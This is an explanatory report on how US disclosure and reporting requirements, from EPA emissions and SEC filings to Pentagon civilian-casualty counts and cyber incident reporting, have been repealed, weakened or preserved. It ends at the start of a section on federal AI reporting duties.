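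Colorado still depends partly on EPA despite its careful drafting. Its companies normally file through EPA's software, which was out of date for most of them in 2026, so the state had to accept late reports while it developed its own forms. New York adopted a new reporting programme in December 2025, partly to guard against a federal repeal, and expects the first reports in June 2027. Iowa and Missouri have sued to stop the programme. States generally cannot require reports from companies with too little connection to them, so even many state programmes together would leave gaps in the national record.

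### Whether publication reduced pollution

The toxics inventory's early results looked impressive. In 1988, as the first reports were coming due, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day EPA first released the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

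But some of the reported improvement was not real. Lori Bennear (2008) studied plants in Massachusetts and estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline there could have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold, after which the totals no longer included their remaining pollution. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors. The monitors did not show the large falls in lead and nitric acid that companies had reported.

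The greenhouse gas totals need similar caution. Industry has reported a 20 per cent drop in carbon emissions since the programme began, but most of it came from coal plant closures, according to AM 920 The Answer's *The EPA wants to end a requirement that large polluters report their greenhouse gas emissions* (2025). Cheap natural gas would have closed many of those plants even without public reports.

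Sorabh Tomar tried to isolate the effect of disclosure in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023). Large plants began measuring their emissions under the programme in 2010, but EPA did not publish figures for individual plants until January 2012. Tomar found that plants cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the data became public, while measurement without publication had no such effect. He attributes the cut mainly to benchmarking, because managers could compare their plant with competitors' plants for the first time, and those who compared badly had a reason to improve.

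The study has only a short baseline period before publication, and few similar US plants were available for comparison because the programme covered most large emitters. Tomar also found signs that plant operators acted because they feared future climate laws. If so, the same data may have less influence when companies expect the government to loosen its rules.

Two other studies, with different comparison groups, found effects of similar size. Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Liang (2021) found that US power plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent compared with plants outside it. Some of this reduction came from companies that owned both kinds of plant and moved emissions to those that did not have to report. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) studied a British law that made listed companies publish their emissions in annual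 reports. These companies' plants cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar plants elsewhere in Europe, even though the European carbon market already published figures for each plant.

Together, these studies make it plausible that publishing the reports reduced pollution modestly, but by much less than the headline falls in reported pollution. They all measure what happened when disclosure began, and none tests whether plants would pollute more if the reports stopped. A repeal would also remove much of the data researchers would need to find out.

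## What happened to financial and corporate disclosure?

Congress can require disclosure by law and still get very little of it. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil and mining companies report what they pay to governments, but the first reports under the current rule were not due until September 2024. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, until the Treasury exempted every domestic company in 2025. Congress has repealed neither law. By contrast, listed companies have published quarterly accounts since 1970 under a requirement that the SEC could end by changing its own rules.

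### Payments to governments by oil and mining companies

Section 1504 of Dodd-Frank requires companies to report the taxes, royalties, bonuses and similar payments they make to governments in order to extract oil, gas or minerals, with a total for each project and each government. Senator Richard Lugar, who co-sponsored the provision, wanted citizens to be able to hold their governments to account for the money.

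The SEC adopted its first rule in August 2012. According to the SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), a federal court vacated it in July 2013. The court found that the SEC had wrongly read the statute as requiring it to make each company's report public, and had not justified its refusal to exempt payments that foreign governments forbid companies to disclose. In June 2016 the SEC adopted a new version that addressed both points. Congress cancelled that version in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act.

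Supporters of the cancellation cited the SEC's estimate that compliance could cost as much as $591 million a year. They also said American companies would have to reveal valuable information to state-owned competitors in China and Russia. That argument is weaker for Western competitors, many of which already had to report. The cancellation put the United States at odds with rules in 30 other countries, according to *U.S. repeal of mining anti-corruption rules*.

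The SEC still had to write another rule, because section 1504 requires one and Congress had cancelled only the regulation. Representative Jeb Hensarling, who argued for the cancellation, acknowledged in the House that the resolution did not repeal section 1504: "I wish it did, but it doesn't." Under the Clean Air Act power behind the greenhouse gas programme, by contrast, EPA "may" require reports but does not have to.

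The new rule also could not be "substantially the same" as the cancelled one. Neither the Congressional Review Act nor any court had defined that phrase, so the SEC consulted the Cambridge and Oxford dictionaries and took "substantially" to mean "to a large degree" or "to a great extent". In principle, a stricter rule would also have been different enough. But Congress had complained about cost and competition, and most of the SEC's changes favoured the companies. The commissioners were divided when they adopted the third version in December 2020 (Grabar, Bell and Janda, *SEC Resource Extraction Payments Final Rule*). The table compares the main changes, listed in a fact sheet (SEC, 2020), with the rule Congress had cancelled.

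| | 2016 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one project | Roughly, the activity under one contract | All similar extraction in one state or province |
| Foreign law or an old contract forbids disclosure | Company must ask for an exemption | Standing exemption, with conditions |
| Smaller companies | Covered | Mostly exempt |
| Legal liability for errors | Higher, because companies "file" the report | Lower, because they only "furnish" it |
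| Deadline after the financial year ends | 150 days | 270 days |

If a company pumps oil from two fields in the same province under separate contracts, the 2016 rule would normally have required it to report the payments for each field. The 2020 rule lets it combine them, so a resident who suspects a corrupt deal over one field sees only the total.

The SEC under President Joe Biden planned to revisit the rule but never did. The reports have become routine, and *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers* (Tucker and Holmes, 2025) lists deadlines in September 2025 and September 2026. Because a statute required the rule, the duty to report survived a lawsuit and a vote of Congress, though the process took fourteen years. The statute did much less to protect the detail in the reports, because Congress had not defined "project" and left the SEC to decide how much each report would reveal.

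### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the same act concerns tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups have funded themselves partly from the mines. A listed company that needs these minerals for its products must ask where they came from. If they appear to come from the region, the company must investigate its supply chain and publish a report.

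The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the SEC's rule but struck down the requirement that a company state that its products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The judges held that this requirement violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. The court reaffirmed the decision in 2015. Companies still had to make their inquiries and publish what they found, but they no longer had to attach a label that shoppers could easily understand.

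The larger change came from the SEC's staff. In April 2017, under an acting chairman who disliked the rule, they announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that made the first inquiry but skipped the supply-chain investigation. The SEC had not proposed, taken comments on or voted on any change to the rule. The statute and the regulation still required the full report.

Even so, more than 1,000 companies a year kept filing, according to the Government Accountability Office. They had already set up systems for questioning their suppliers, and a company that stopped would have been relying on a staff statement that the next chairman could withdraw. The non-enforcement announcement therefore did less damage than its text suggests. It is less clear how much the continued filing mattered, since the same office reported in 2024 that it had found no empirical evidence that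 the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo.

### Company ownership

The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to make it harder to hide money in anonymous shell companies. Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. Companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, the names of the people who ultimately owned or controlled them. Investigators could see the reports, as could banks with the company's consent, but the public could not.

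The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report. Small-business associations sued, and in the winter of 2024–25 courts suspended and reinstated the deadline several times. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies. Later that month it exempted all domestic companies through an interim final rule. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file, which made up well under 1 per cent of the original total.

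The legal basis was a clause in the act. Congress had exempted 23 kinds of entity, such as banks and large operating companies, most of which answered to another regulator or were unlikely to be shells. The clause let the Treasury secretary exempt any other "class of entities" if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security had to agree in writing.

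The Treasury can point out that the clause sets no limit on the size of an exempt class. But Congress defined a reporting company as one created under the law of a US state, or a foreign one registered in a state, and exempting every company in the first group leaves most of the act without effect. Courts tend to be suspicious of such a reading. However, a court can rule only if somebody with standing sues, and an outsider would struggle to show harm from losing reports it was never allowed to read.

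The politics also reversed Wilson's usual pattern. Millions of small firms had to disclose, each facing a modest task and a frightening penalty for failing to do it, and their associations were well organised. The main users of the disclosures were police and prosecutors, who work for the government that was ending the requirement.

### The federal climate rule

The SEC based its climate disclosure rule on its general power to protect investors, as no statute required it to mandate such disclosure. On 6 March 2024, after more than 24,000 comments, three Democratic commissioners outvoted two Republicans to adopt the rule, Newsday (2026) reported. Companies would have had to describe climate risks that were material, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision to buy or sell, and report severe-weather losses above a threshold. Large companies would also have had to report any material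 greenhouse gas emissions.

Republican states and business groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, and environmental groups sued because they thought it did too little. On 4 April 2024 the SEC, under the same commission that had adopted the rule, suspended it until the courts decided, so it was already on hold when the administration changed.

On 27 March 2025 the new commission voted to stop defending the rule, but in July it asked the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court with the case, to decide whether the rule was lawful. A decision against the rule would have spared the SEC the work of repealing it and might have bound later commissions. The judges declined on 12 September 2025, writing that the rule's fate was the SEC's "responsibility to determine". They paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through notice and comment or defended it again.

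The SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rule on 29 May 2026, when the commission had three Republican members and no Democrats. The agency took comments until 3 August, and the rule was still awaiting final rescission later that month, according to Duman (2026), in *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*.

### Whether the SEC had the power to adopt it

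In its proposal, *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), the SEC argues first that it never had the authority to adopt the rules, though it could have relied on cost alone. It bases this argument on lists that Congress wrote in the 1930s. Schedule A of the Securities Act of 1933 names 32 items that a company must disclose when it sells securities to the public, such as its capital structure and its directors' pay. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has 12 similar categories for companies whose shares trade on an exchange.

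Congress let the SEC add to Schedule A when "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC now reads that power as covering only disclosures that resemble the listed items, which concern a company's business or finances. It accepts, for example, its existing rule that companies name the shareholders selling in an offering, because Schedule A already requires companies to disclose what securities insiders hold. It finds nothing in the lists that resembles scenario analysis or an internal carbon price. Without such a limit, it says, it could demand disclosure on almost any subject that some group of investors found relevant.

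The SEC argues that restricting the duty to material emissions doesn't solve the problem, because a company would have to measure its emissions before it could tell whether they were material. It also argues that states, not the SEC, regulate how boards run companies, and that a choice this costly and controversial belongs to Congress.

Dewey (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, replies that the SEC is reading a restriction into an open-ended grant of authority. The 1933 act refers to "such other information" as the SEC may require. The SEC has used this authority to add or update requirements on risk factors in the 1960s, environmental risks in the 1970s, management's discussion of results in the 1980s and executives' stock pay in the 1990s. Dewey argues that none of these requirements has a direct counterpart in Schedule A.

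The SEC itself relies on one of those additions. It calls the climate rule unnecessary partly because management's discussion must already cover any known trend with a material effect on a company's results. The SEC could say that this requirement fits the lists because it is about finances. But the climate rule's section on storm losses is largely about finances too, so the argument is stronger against some parts of the rule than against the whole.

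A court would decide the question itself, as it would with EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act. If the SEC won, later commissions would have trouble requiring any disclosure, on climate or anything else, that isn't closely tied to a company's finances. Dewey thinks the SEC appears to want that result. An ordinary repeal, by contrast, would leave the next commission free to start again.

The proposal's policy reasoning looks more vulnerable to legal challenge. The SEC estimates that rescission would save companies $4.9 billion a year but, like EPA in its greenhouse gas proposal, does not estimate what users of the disclosures would lose. It also rejected keeping part of the rule, saying that it lacked authority and that the parts were too interconnected. In the car safety case, the Supreme Court sent a rescission back because the agency had ignored an obvious alternative. Law360's *SEC Climate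 Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates already question whether the reversal is legal.

Public pension managers urged the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rule (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Organised users like these can help keep a disclosure duty in force. But no company ever filed a report under the rule, so the managers were asking for data they had never had and could not show that anyone depended on it.

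### Why quarterly reports have been harder to remove

According to the SEC, the 1934 act says only that the agency "may" require quarterly reports. That is weaker legal protection than section 1504 gives to reports on oil payments. But quarterly reports have an enormous number of regular users, and many of them wrote to the SEC in 2026.

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let each company replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Companies would still have to file an annual report and announce certain major events. The SEC estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company about $330,000 a year and one half-yearly report about $132,000, so switching would save roughly $198,000 a year.

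By the 6 July deadline, the SEC had received more than 63,000 individual letters, about 99 per cent of them opposed to the plan, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Other counts are much higher. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, had tracked more than 170,000 original letters by 8 August, 99.5 per cent of them opposed, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The totals depend on what each counter treats as a separate letter, but the share opposed barely changes.

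Most of the objectors were individual investors. Organisations also objected, including the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, according to its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that professional bodies for investment advisers, financial planners and analysts joined them. Some current and former public companies objected too.

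Critics doubt that companies would save as much as the SEC expects. Many companies already prepare quarterly figures for their boards and have promised them to their lenders, so the change might only end public access to those figures. Outside auditors now review a company's accounts three times between annual audits, but under the change they would do so only once. Insiders would also have longer to trade on results that the public had not seen.

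Supporters say that less frequent reporting would free managers from chasing short-term results. But the SEC itself cites evidence from the United Kingdom and Singapore that reporting less often had little effect on companies' investment decisions, which weakens that argument and some of the opponents' fears. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said that many of the letter writers misunderstand a proposal that gives companies a choice, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). But companies would make that choice, and investors in a company that switched would have to accept it or sell their shares.

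The proposal was still pending in late November. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) records a staff meeting with the Council of Institutional Investors on 24 November. The SEC can adopt the proposal even if most comment letters oppose it. Proposals from May 2026 would also reduce other parts of periodic reporting by allowing more than 80 per cent of public companies to disclose less because of their size. That change is harder to explain to the public than semiannual reporting, and it does not focus on a single familiar document.

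### How mortgage data found defenders

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required lenders to report where they made home loans, so that residents could see whether banks were avoiding their neighbourhoods. Congress originally set the law to expire in 1980, but extended it and then made it permanent in the late 1980s. In 1989 Congress also required lenders to report the race, sex and income of applicants, including those they turned down.

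Community groups could use the figures to challenge bank mergers. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, bank regulators consider how well a bank serves poorer areas when it asks to merge or expand. A group with good data could object to a merger, which gave a bank in a hurry a reason to negotiate. The regulators used the same data to look for discrimination, so both they and the community groups would notice at once if the reports stopped.

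In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which runs the system, raised the reporting threshold from 25 mortgages a year to 100. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an association of local groups, and other plaintiffs sued. In September 2022 a federal judge struck down the higher threshold for mortgages because the bureau's cost-benefit analysis was flawed, and smaller lenders had to report again. The coalition had the lawyers to bring a case and could show that its members used the missing data in their work, while users of the ownership reports had no comparable organization.

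Defenders of disclosure have sometimes lost. In 2018 Congress exempted lenders that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year from reporting many of the newer data fields. Because the exemption was a statute, nobody could challenge it as a badly reasoned regulation.

### Climate reports in California and Europe

Companies that escape the federal climate rule may still have to report under California law. In 2023 the state passed two laws that together cover about 5,000 large companies, including private ones that the SEC doesn't usually regulate. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

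The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing among other things that the laws compel speech. In August 2025 a district judge refused to block either law. In November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked SB 261 while it considered the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. It heard arguments in January 2026. SB 253 was still in effect in June, according to Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), and Duman puts its first emissions deadline a few days after the SEC stopped taking comments in August. California had said it would not penalise companies for gaps in their first reports if they made a good-faith effort. The same legislature passed both laws in the same year, but so far SB 253, which requires numbers, has fared better in court than SB 261, which requires companies to describe their risks.

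The SEC cites California's laws as one reason investors will still get climate information without a federal rule. As Dewey notes, the same administration has issued executive orders against state climate policies, so the SEC is counting on a source of data that the White House opposes.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, went much further than either. It would have required about 50,000 companies to report on their effects on the environment and society as well as the risks they faced. The largest published their first reports in 2025. By then the European Commission had proposed cutting the directive back through an "omnibus", a measure that amends several laws at once. In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. In December its negotiators agreed to limit the requirement to companies with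 more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which removes well over four-fifths of those originally covered.

The EU agreed to cut this directive back within about three years of adopting it, even though European legislation is supposed to be hard to change. It did so under pressure from companies that said the directive was making them less competitive. Most of the companies that benefited from the cuts had never filed a report, so, like the opponents of the SEC's rule, they were resisting costs they had not yet incurred. The largest companies still have to report specific figures on emissions and climate risk, and Dewey finds that these requirements exceed what the SEC asked for in 2024 in many respects.

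## What happened to security and government reporting?

The US government has to report on its own conduct as well as collect reports from companies. Two of its reporting duties, both on civilian deaths from US strikes, are useful to compare because one rested on an executive order and the other rests on a statute. President Barack Obama created the first in July 2016, and President Trump revoked it in March 2019. Congress created the second in section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. The Pentagon still publishes that report every year, though it has recently done so months late and has far fewer people to investigate the deaths.

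### Two counts of civilian deaths

Obama's order covered strikes on terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, which in 2016 meant places such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. It called for the government to release the number of strikes and an assessment of combatant and non-combatant deaths (Military Times, 2019). The published totals combined strikes by the military and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), so the government could release them without admitting which covert strikes the CIA had carried out.

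The two duties overlapped less than their subject suggests.

| | Obama's 2016 order | Section 1057 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Defense |
| Whose operations | The whole US government | The military only |
| Where | Outside areas of active hostilities | Anywhere |
| What it counts | Strikes, combatant deaths and civilian deaths | Operations that killed or injured civilians |
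| Publication | Unclassified summary each year | Public since a 2018 amendment, with a security exception |

The revocation therefore ended the only regular official figures that included CIA strikes. It also ended the count of strikes that, by the government's account, killed no civilians. The order had produced just one annual report, in January 2017, which listed 53 strikes and one civilian death for 2016.

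Officials cited duplication and paperwork as reasons for the revocation. In *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order Entitled “Revocation of Reporting Requirement”*, Russ Vought (2019), then acting budget director, wrote that the revocation would relieve agencies of an "administrative burden". He also wrote that its effect on government costs would be "de minimis", or too small to matter. The burden argument is no stronger for the surviving report. Its cover lists an estimated cost of about $2,450, nearly all for labour. That can hardly include the investigations behind the report's figures, but the Pentagon needs those investigations for its own purposes too.

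The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, and Congress allowed for it in section 1057. The report may have a classified annex, and the defence secretary can withhold the rest from the public by certifying that publication would threaten national security, as the White House acknowledged in the revocation order. An administration worried about revealing secrets could have asked for a similar exception to the duty to report on drone strikes.

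### What the surviving report leaves out

The statute sets a deadline of 1 May for the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties. The Pentagon delivered and published its report on 2024 in mid-July 2025, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Releases 2024 Civilian Casualties Report* (2025). The next report reached Congress on 11 August 2026, more than three months late, as The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reported. The department also posted that report on its website.

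That document, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to US forces, all from three air strikes in Yemen. The deadliest hit the port of Ras Isa on 17 April and killed 80 civilians. The report is a substantial admission, but it contains at least one careless error. For a strike near Saada, the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it swaps the two numbers. Only the table's figures fit the report's total.

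The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, counted at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the same campaign. The Pentagon's death toll is more than a third lower. The gap may narrow, because the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen when it compiled the figures.

A larger omission concerns the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept reports that these strikes killed more than 120 people in 2025 and describes the victims as civilians, while the administration calls them "narcoterrorists". The Pentagon does not count people as civilians if they have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, and it reported no civilian casualties in the region. Section 1057 requires reporting only on operations that harmed civilians, so the report gives neither the number of boat strikes nor the number of dead.

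Obama's order would probably have required the government to publish both figures, because the order covered combatant deaths too and the administration describes its targets as terrorists. Readers could then have disputed who the dead were while having an official total. The remaining reporting requirement lets the Pentagon decide who was a combatant before it reports, and leave those people out.

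The report can still improve when outsiders press for corrections. The 2026 edition added a teenage boy to the known victims of an April 2018 strike in Somalia, after civil society groups supplied new information. The military had previously acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child.

But the Pentagon now has much less capacity to do this work. One official told The Intercept that the team assessing civilian harm at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had shrunk from ten people to one. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that parts of the department had stopped funding the system for managing civilian harm data, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes the findings as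 violations of both federal law and the Pentagon's own policy.

Congress will see the full effect in the report on 2026, which must cover the war with Iran. The head of Central Command told senators in May that the command had one active civilian casualty investigation, after using 13,629 munitions. If the team finds few cases, its report will be short, but the Pentagon could still meet the reporting requirement by delivering it on time.

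### The law that ended reports by default

Most reports that agencies owe Congress attract less attention than those on civilian deaths. By the 1990s there were thousands of reporting requirements, and many lawmakers thought they wasted agencies' time. Senators John McCain and Carl Levin sponsored the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995, which ended or changed about 200 reports at once and required the president to propose others to end or change. It also set an expiry date for the regular reports on a 1993 list, unless Congress specifically exempted them. That date eventually fell on 15 May 2000, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*.

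Lawmakers were far more cautious when they had to decide report by report which ones to end. President Bill Clinton proposed ending or changing about 400. McCain and Levin asked the committees that received these reports whether they objected, and the list shrank to 187, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Reports Elimination Act of 1998* (1998). The final law ended 120 and modified 11, as OMB's *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress* records. Under the 1995 act, by contrast, a committee that wanted to keep a report on the 1993 list had to get Congress to exempt it.

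Many of the reports were probably no loss. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, found that agencies already did little or no work on about 90 per cent of those in the 1998 bill. The bill listed a report on the size and condition of California's tule elk herd, for example, but also one on foreign ownership of farmland, which later became a national security concern in Congress. Because agencies had already stopped writing most of the reports without permission, the office expected the whole bill to save only about $1 million in its first year. Such low savings weaken the burden argument here too.

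The expiry date also ended the legal requirement for annual reports on the finances of Social Security and Medicare. The trustees of both programmes kept publishing them, and Congress restored the requirement in 2004 through an exemption reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Those reports had a large and attentive audience, but an obscure report could disappear on the same day and people outside the agency might not know.

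### A public site without a complete list

In December 2022 Congress tried to make missing reports easier to notice. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act requires agencies, with limited exceptions, to send their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) for a public website between 30 and 60 days after the reports go to Congress. If an agency misses a deadline, the site should list the report as missing, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A committee chair can ask in writing to keep a report off the site.

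The site opened in December 2023. According to GPO, it held 500 reports by October 2024 and more than 1,000, from 90 agencies, about 18 months later. But the Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) found that "most of what Congress is owed isn't in it yet".

Nobody has a full list of the reports that agencies owe, which is part of the difficulty. The clerk of the House publishes a list every year, but it includes only reports that the law addresses to the full House or Senate. Thousands more go to committees, as the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* explains. Section 1057 reports go to the defence committees, so a list like the clerk's would omit them. The site can't reliably flag a report as missing if GPO doesn't know that an agency owes it.

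### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Cyber attacks led the government to create several channels for learning from security failures. The best known was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order by President Joe Biden. Its members came from government and industry, and it investigated major incidents much as crash investigators study air accidents. It could not compel companies to give evidence. Still, in a 2024 report it concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service was preventable, and it criticised the company's security culture.

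In January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. It said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and concentrate on national security. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, and it never published its findings. Dismissing the members was enough to stop the inquiry, so the department did not need to revoke Biden's order.

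### An incident-reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress gave cyber incident reporting a firmer legal basis. In March 2022, after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Operators of important services such as power and water will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.

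But the duty starts only when the agency finishes a rule saying who must report and what counts as a serious incident. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a department shutdown. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in late November. More than four and a half years after the act passed, no company has had to file a report under it.

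Many commenters on the draft wanted it to cover less, demand less work and fit better with other federal agencies' existing requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Duplication is a reasonable concern, because a bank or a power company may already report the same attack to another regulator. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

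The administration has not said it wants to abandon the rule, so this looks more like slow work on a disputed regulation than an attempt to end the reporting duty. Until the rule is finished, though, the effect on users is much the same. Only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to the agency, which relies on voluntary reports from everyone else. The statute set a deadline for the rule but did not make any part of the reporting duty take effect automatically if the agency missed it.

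### A popular law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address, with the government or each other, but doesn't require them to. Companies that share are protected from certain lawsuits and from antitrust law, and what they give the government is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

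Congress set these protections to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. They lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress restored them each time through a funding bill. A third extension, in September 2026, moved the expiry date to 11 December.

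Nearly everyone involved says they want the law to continue. The companies that share the data are its natural defenders, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups have pressed Congress to renew it. Members of both parties support a long extension, and the House included one lasting until 2035 in its defence bill. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants the renewal to ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

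Wilson's theory would predict an easy renewal, since well-organised companies benefit and few people lose. But the expiry date gave Senator Paul leverage in a separate dispute about free speech. Without an expiry date, he would have needed a majority to remove the protections.

The damage so far seems limited. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share data on threats, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, which is harder to measure. He also wants the law to cover newer threats such as distillation attacks, which copy an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Congress has had little opportunity to update the law while it argues over each extension.

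### A revocation that removed existing records

When Trump ended the drone-strike count, the figures already published stayed public. The closure of a federal police database in 2025 did more damage to existing data. Biden had ordered the Justice Department in 2022 to create the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which opened in December 2023 and held records of serious misconduct by federal officers. The public could not search it, but police agencies could use it to check whether a job applicant had a disciplinary record elsewhere in the government.

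Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department shut the database. Agencies could no longer add records or search the old ones. The White House objected to the whole order, which it considered hostile to the police. Both administrations had once supported the idea of a database, as Trump's own 2020 order on policing had called for a shared one on officers who used excessive force.

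The agencies that supplied the records still have their personnel files. But an employer must now know which agency to ask, and an applicant with something to hide may leave the job at that agency off the application.

### Why nobody can easily force the government to report

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. William Richardson lacked it in the case about CIA spending, and members of Congress usually lack it too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members argued that a new law had reduced Congress's power. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because any loss belonged to Congress and not to them personally. A whole chamber can vote to sue, but the president's party often controls that chamber.

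Plaintiffs have a better chance if a statute requires that the information be made public. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the commission's refusal to make a lobbying group disclose its finances. Researchers who study civilian deaths could try a similar argument if the Pentagon stopped publishing its section 1057 report. They would struggle if the law required only a report to a congressional committee. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), an appeals court in Washington refused to review the quality of a report to Congress, reasoning that Congress could judge the report itself.

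Even a successful lawsuit would probably produce the missing document without improving its contents. A judge might order the Pentagon to publish a late report, but the judge would be very reluctant to decide whether the men on a particular boat were combatants. Anyone can also request existing records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. But the act doesn't require an agency to investigate a strike or write a report, and the agency can withhold properly classified material.

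Inspectors general can investigate without proving an injury, as the Pentagon's did in May 2026, but they can only recommend changes, and a president can dismiss them. The remaining option is for Congress to withhold money. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes. The Pentagon needs a new authorisation act every year, so lawmakers can regularly attach such conditions if a majority wants the information enough to insist on it.

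## What happened to the first federal AI reporting duties?

Between 2020 and 2023, the federal government created three AI reporting duties. The second Trump administration revoked the requirement that developers report on their most powerful models, kept the requirement that agencies list their own uses of AI, and narrowed the requirement that companies report crashes of automated vehicles. In June 2026, it also set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can show the government their top models before release. The government has refused to publish the arrangement's terms.

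### Reports on the largest models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security, the economy or public health. In practice, the duty applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and to owners of very large computing clusters.

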